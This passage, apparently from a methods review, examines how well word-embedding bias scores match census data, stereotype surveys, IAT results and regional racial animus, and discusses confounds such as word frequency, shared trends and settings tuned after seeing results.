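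In the table, the fit (r²) is the share of the variance in scores that a straight line explains within the decade. The balanced score is the score the line predicts for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men. The held-out fit uses a line fitted to the other eight decades and is calculated from the prediction errors in the study's appendix.

| Decade | Fit | Balanced score | Held-out fit |
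|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 0.23 | −0.042 | 0.22 |
| 1920s | 0.22 | −0.045 | 0.17 |
| 1930s | 0.29 | −0.031 | 0.26 |
| 1940s | 0.21 | −0.036 | 0.20 |
| 1950s | 0.21 | −0.049 | 0.08 |
| 1960s | 0.28 | −0.043 | 0.23 |
| 1970s | 0.18 | −0.034 | 0.06 |
| 1980s | 0.26 | −0.034 | 0.20 |
| 1990s | 0.12 | −0.028 | −0.21 |

The scores correlate significantly with census data in every decade, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.54. They therefore contain information about employment, but an individual occupation's score is a poor predictor of its share of women.

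The result held when Garg and colleagues replaced SGNS with SVD, which gave fits of 0.20 to 0.37, and when they transformed the census percentages. In more recent text, the fit for the same 66 occupations was 0.50 with word2vec vectors from Google News, 0.15 with GloVe vectors from web pages and 0.11 with GloVe vectors from Wikipedia. The word2vec and GloVe models differ in algorithm and text, so either could explain the difference in fit. Because other researchers had trained most of the vectors, these checks don't isolate the effect of the context window, frequency threshold or dimension.

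From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved steadily towards zero while women's share of these occupations rose. On the lines Garg and colleagues fitted, a score of −0.04 corresponds to an occupation with 68 per cent women in the 1950s and 13 per cent in the 1990s. This doesn't fit their conclusion that a given score corresponds to about the same share of women in any decade.

The score of a balanced occupation rose by 0.020 between those decades, about as much as the line for all decades combined predicts when an occupation goes from 10 to 50 per cent women. Part of the average trend therefore comes from something that affected occupations whether or not their workforce changed. Writers may have started to mention women in all kinds of work, or female words may have become more frequent, which can move bias scores even in shuffled text. The same shift explains why the other decades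 predict the 1990s so badly. The negative held-out fit means that predicting the 1990s average for every occupation would have been more accurate than using the other decades.

### Ratings of stereotypes

The scores could match the census perfectly without measuring stereotypes, because embeddings trained on accurate reporting about a mostly female profession would also place *nurse* near *she*. To separate stereotypes from actual employment, Garg and colleagues used 44 occupations that online workers had rated as stereotypically female or male. The ratings explained 66 per cent of the variance in the Google News scores, and the census explained 45 per cent. With both in one regression, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the census added little (p = 0.20).

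They also removed the part of the scores and ratings that the census explains, and reported a correlation of 0.81 between the remainders. Their regression tables imply about 0.63, which is still good evidence that the text contains stereotypes beyond the facts of employment. But the raters were recent, so this doesn't show that the same was true in the 1950s.

In surveys from 1977 and 1990, participants rated how strongly 230 personality adjectives were associated with women or men. These ratings explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in the SGNS scores for the matching decades.

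Comparing changes over time is more useful for history. In 1933 and 1969, researchers asked Princeton students which traits they associated with Chinese people. For the 12 traits with enough data, changes in the students' answers correlated at 0.69 with changes in the traits' closeness to Chinese surnames in the embeddings. A drift that affected all 12 traits equally could not produce this correlation. The correlation is the study's best evidence that embeddings capture changing attitudes, but with 12 traits its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.90, and the students came from one university.

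### Which beliefs embeddings recover

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, such as a steak, on scales of class, race and gender. They compared these ratings with the words' positions on embedding axes built from opposites such as *rich* and *poor*. Course slides from Complexity Explorer (2023) that appear to show this comparison give correlations of 0.87 and 0.93 for gender, depending on the weighting. For older text, Kozlowski and colleagues used ratings from the 1950s, in which 30 college students rated 349 words on 20 scales, such as hard to soft. Ratings from the same period as the text are a better check than modern ones, because a word's associations may have changed since.

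Kozlowski and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, since errors in the survey should only weaken the correlation. But they also chose items that differ widely on the scales, which strengthens it. If a score is the true association plus random error, its correlation with the truth is

r = s / √( s² + e² )

Here s is the standard deviation of the true associations, and e is the standard deviation of the error. The correlation is 0.95 if s is three times e, but only 0.45 if s is half of e. The same vectors can therefore look excellent or poor depending on which words the researcher tests.

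The broadest comparison with surveys is *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020). Joseph and Morgan asked 247 people to rate 57 identities, such as *thug*, *judge* and *secretary*, on 17 dimensions including gender, race, age and goodness. They added three earlier datasets and tested 12 published sets of vectors with several scoring formulas. The average correlation between the embedding scores and the survey ratings was 0.32. Embeddings recovered beliefs about gender well and beliefs about race poorly. They tended to recover a dimension better when the survey ratings on it had higher variance (correlation 0.91). Joseph and Morgan warn that a list of strongly racialised but ungendered identities might reverse the results for race and gender.

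The choice of vectors could also lower the correlation by up to 0.35. GloVe vectors with 50 dimensions, trained on Twitter, did worst, and the differences among 300-dimensional models were smaller. No model was best overall, and nine of the 12 gave the highest correlation for at least one dimension of belief. A model that does best on gender may therefore be a poor choice for measuring beliefs about age.

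Joseph and Morgan also tested whether embeddings put pairs of identities in the same order as the survey. With the best measure for each dimension, the embeddings matched the survey in 75 per cent of the comparisons in their own data, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was almost perfect for extreme beliefs and much less consistent for neutral ones. This is a problem for historians, because a stereotype that fades over a century moves from the range where embeddings agree with surveys into the range where they often don't.

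### Reaction times

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures associations without asking people for their opinions. As *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) explains, participants sort words or pictures using two keys, each assigned to two categories. One key might stand for women and family in one round, and for women and career in another. If people are faster in the first round, the test scores women as more closely associated with family than with career.

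WEAT uses the design of the IAT, with cosines in place of reaction times. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used GloVe vectors trained on web text to reproduce a range of known IAT results, including a preference for flowers over insects and associations with race and gender. The vectors also reflected the real distribution of women and men across occupations and first names.

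These results show that ordinary text contains the associations, but they are a limited test of WEAT. Most of the comparisons concern biases that psychologists had already found, so they don't show how often WEAT would find a bias that people lack. WEAT's effect sizes also aren't comparable with the IAT's, because WEAT divides by the variation between words, whereas the IAT measures variation in people's responses.

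The IAT is also a disputed standard. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a long debate over what the test measures and notes that IAT results correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. A WEAT score that matches IAT results could therefore differ from survey results.

Agreement between embeddings and psychological tests is more informative when theory did not predict the pattern. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Kurdi and colleagues of 20 social groups. One theory holds that stereotypes of warmth and competence are unrelated or even opposed, so people may see a group as friendly but not smart. In both the embeddings and the IAT, groups that scored higher on warmth also scored higher on competence. This could partly be because *friendly* and *smart* are both positive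 words, so a general preference for some groups would raise both scores.

### Regional bias and the frequency of names

A strong correlation with an outside measure can still come from an artefact, as Van Loon and colleagues showed in *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022). They computed WEAT scores for Black and White names from social media posts in different American metropolitan areas. Areas with more anti-Black scores also had more racial animus by several other measures, even after they controlled for social and demographic differences.

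The correlations disappeared after also controlling for how often Black names occurred relative to White names. Embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words and near negative words. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in local posts and end up closer to unpleasant words, regardless of what the posts say about Black people. If animus is also higher in those areas, WEAT scores correlate with it without detecting any hostility in the posts.

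A partial correlation shows how the control works:

r(bias, animus, given frequency) = ( r(b,a) − r(b,f) × r(a,f) ) / √( (1 − r(b,f)²) × (1 − r(a,f)²) )

The letters stand for bias, animus and name frequency. If bias and animus have correlations of −0.7 and −0.6 with name frequency, frequency alone would produce a correlation of 0.42 between them. After controlling for frequency, an observed correlation of 0.42 would fall to zero, and one of 0.60 would fall to about 0.32.

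Controlling for name frequency could remove too much if people in hostile areas avoid mentioning Black people, because name frequency would then be partly a result of animus. Researchers could check by deleting posts at random until the ratio of Black to White names is the same in every area, then retraining the embeddings.

Historical studies have the same problem. When a group's population grows, its names become more frequent, and its WEAT score may improve even if attitudes don't. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* links stronger gender stereotypes to economic development and individualism, using translated IAT word lists and vectors from 82 Wikipedia editions. International comparisons like this need a similar check, because richer countries may also produce more text in their languages, which would affect the vectors.

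### Two series that rise together

Women's share of the workforce, television ownership and life expectancy all rose over the twentieth century. A bias score with a steady trend will correlate with all three. Suppose two unrelated series each rise by 1 unit per decade for nine decades, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The trend contributes a variance of 6.67 to each series, so their expected correlation is 6.67/7.67, or 0.87.

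Detrending removes this agreement, either by subtracting a straight line from each series or by comparing the changes from one decade to the next. In the example, the expected correlation between the changes is zero. But nine decades give only eight changes, and a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant, so detrending a short series can hide a real link.

Following many occupations gives more evidence. A regression can give each occupation and each decade its own level:

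score = occupation's level + decade's level + b × women's share + error

The decade levels account for anything that shifts all occupations by the same amount, such as a general rise in the frequency of *she*. The occupation levels account for lasting differences between occupations, such as nurses and engineers. The coefficient b then shows whether the occupations that gained the most women also moved furthest towards the female words.

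Garg and colleagues included a separate level for each decade but not for each occupation. The slope barely changed, going from 0.00025 to 0.00024 per percentage point, so the link with the census doesn't depend on a trend shared across occupations. The link could still come mostly from lasting differences between occupations, in which case it would be weak evidence that embeddings track change.

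### Choices made after seeing the results

*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* chose settings for their fit with a record, which can make the fit look better than it is. If 20 equally good settings have independent errors of 0.10 in their correlations with a census, the highest correlation will be about 0.19 too high on average. Models trained on the same text share some of their errors, so the overstatement is usually smaller. Garg and colleagues say they did not tune their vectors or word lists, which makes their results more convincing.

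Researchers who tune the settings should choose them on some decades and test them once on others. Leaving out one decade in the middle is a fairly easy test, because the line is fitted to the decades on both sides. A stricter test is to fit the line to the decades up to the 1950s and predict the rest.

Researchers have similar freedom when they match changes in bias to historical events. Garg and colleagues found a sharp break between the 1960s and 1970s in which adjectives the models associated with women, and linked it to the women's movement. That was the largest break for adjectives in the SGNS models, but the largest for occupations came between the 1980s and 1990s. In the SVD models, the largest break for both came between the 1970s and 1980s. A historian could connect any of these dates to the women's movement, for example by assuming that its effects took time. Both this link and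 the one between the Cultural Revolution and bias in the *People's Daily* need a prediction made in advance, or a comparison with groups that the event should not have affected.

A useful prediction specifies the words, settings, direction and date before training. Garg and colleagues made such a prediction after finding that words for competence, such as *intelligent* and *logical*, moved towards words for women by 0.005 per decade from 1960 to 1990. At that rate, they would be equally close to words for women and men shortly after 2020. Researchers could now test this on text from the 2020s.

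### Reading the passages

Recent work treats embeddings more explicitly as measuring instruments. In *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, Plisiecki (2026) argues that vectors that predict well can still measure badly. He proposes that a score should be traceable to language, not driven by word frequency, and stable when researchers resample the text. In one of his tests, annotators label the words nearest to an axis without knowing what it is meant to represent. If they can't agree that the words concern social class, for instance, the researcher shouldn't call it a class axis.

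Deng and Li compared their fitness-app scores with human ratings and later exercise. They also reviewed the words that define each axis and checked that the axis and the order of its words stayed stable over time. They interpret the scores as measures of what users express, which may differ from what users feel.

The most direct way to check a historical shift is to read some of the text behind it. The researcher can draw random passages about nurses from the 1950s and the 1990s, mix them, remove the dates, and have two people judge whether each passage presents nursing as women's work. Suppose they say yes for 50 of 100 passages from the 1950s and 30 of 100 from the 1990s. That fall of 20 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7 to 33) would support reading the shift as a change in how writers portray nurses.

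If the readers find no difference, the shift may come from word frequencies or from passages that never mention nurses, since both also affect the vectors for *she* and *he*. Reading the most influential documents can then help researchers find the cause, but they should keep these documents separate from the random sample, because they may differ greatly from typical passages.
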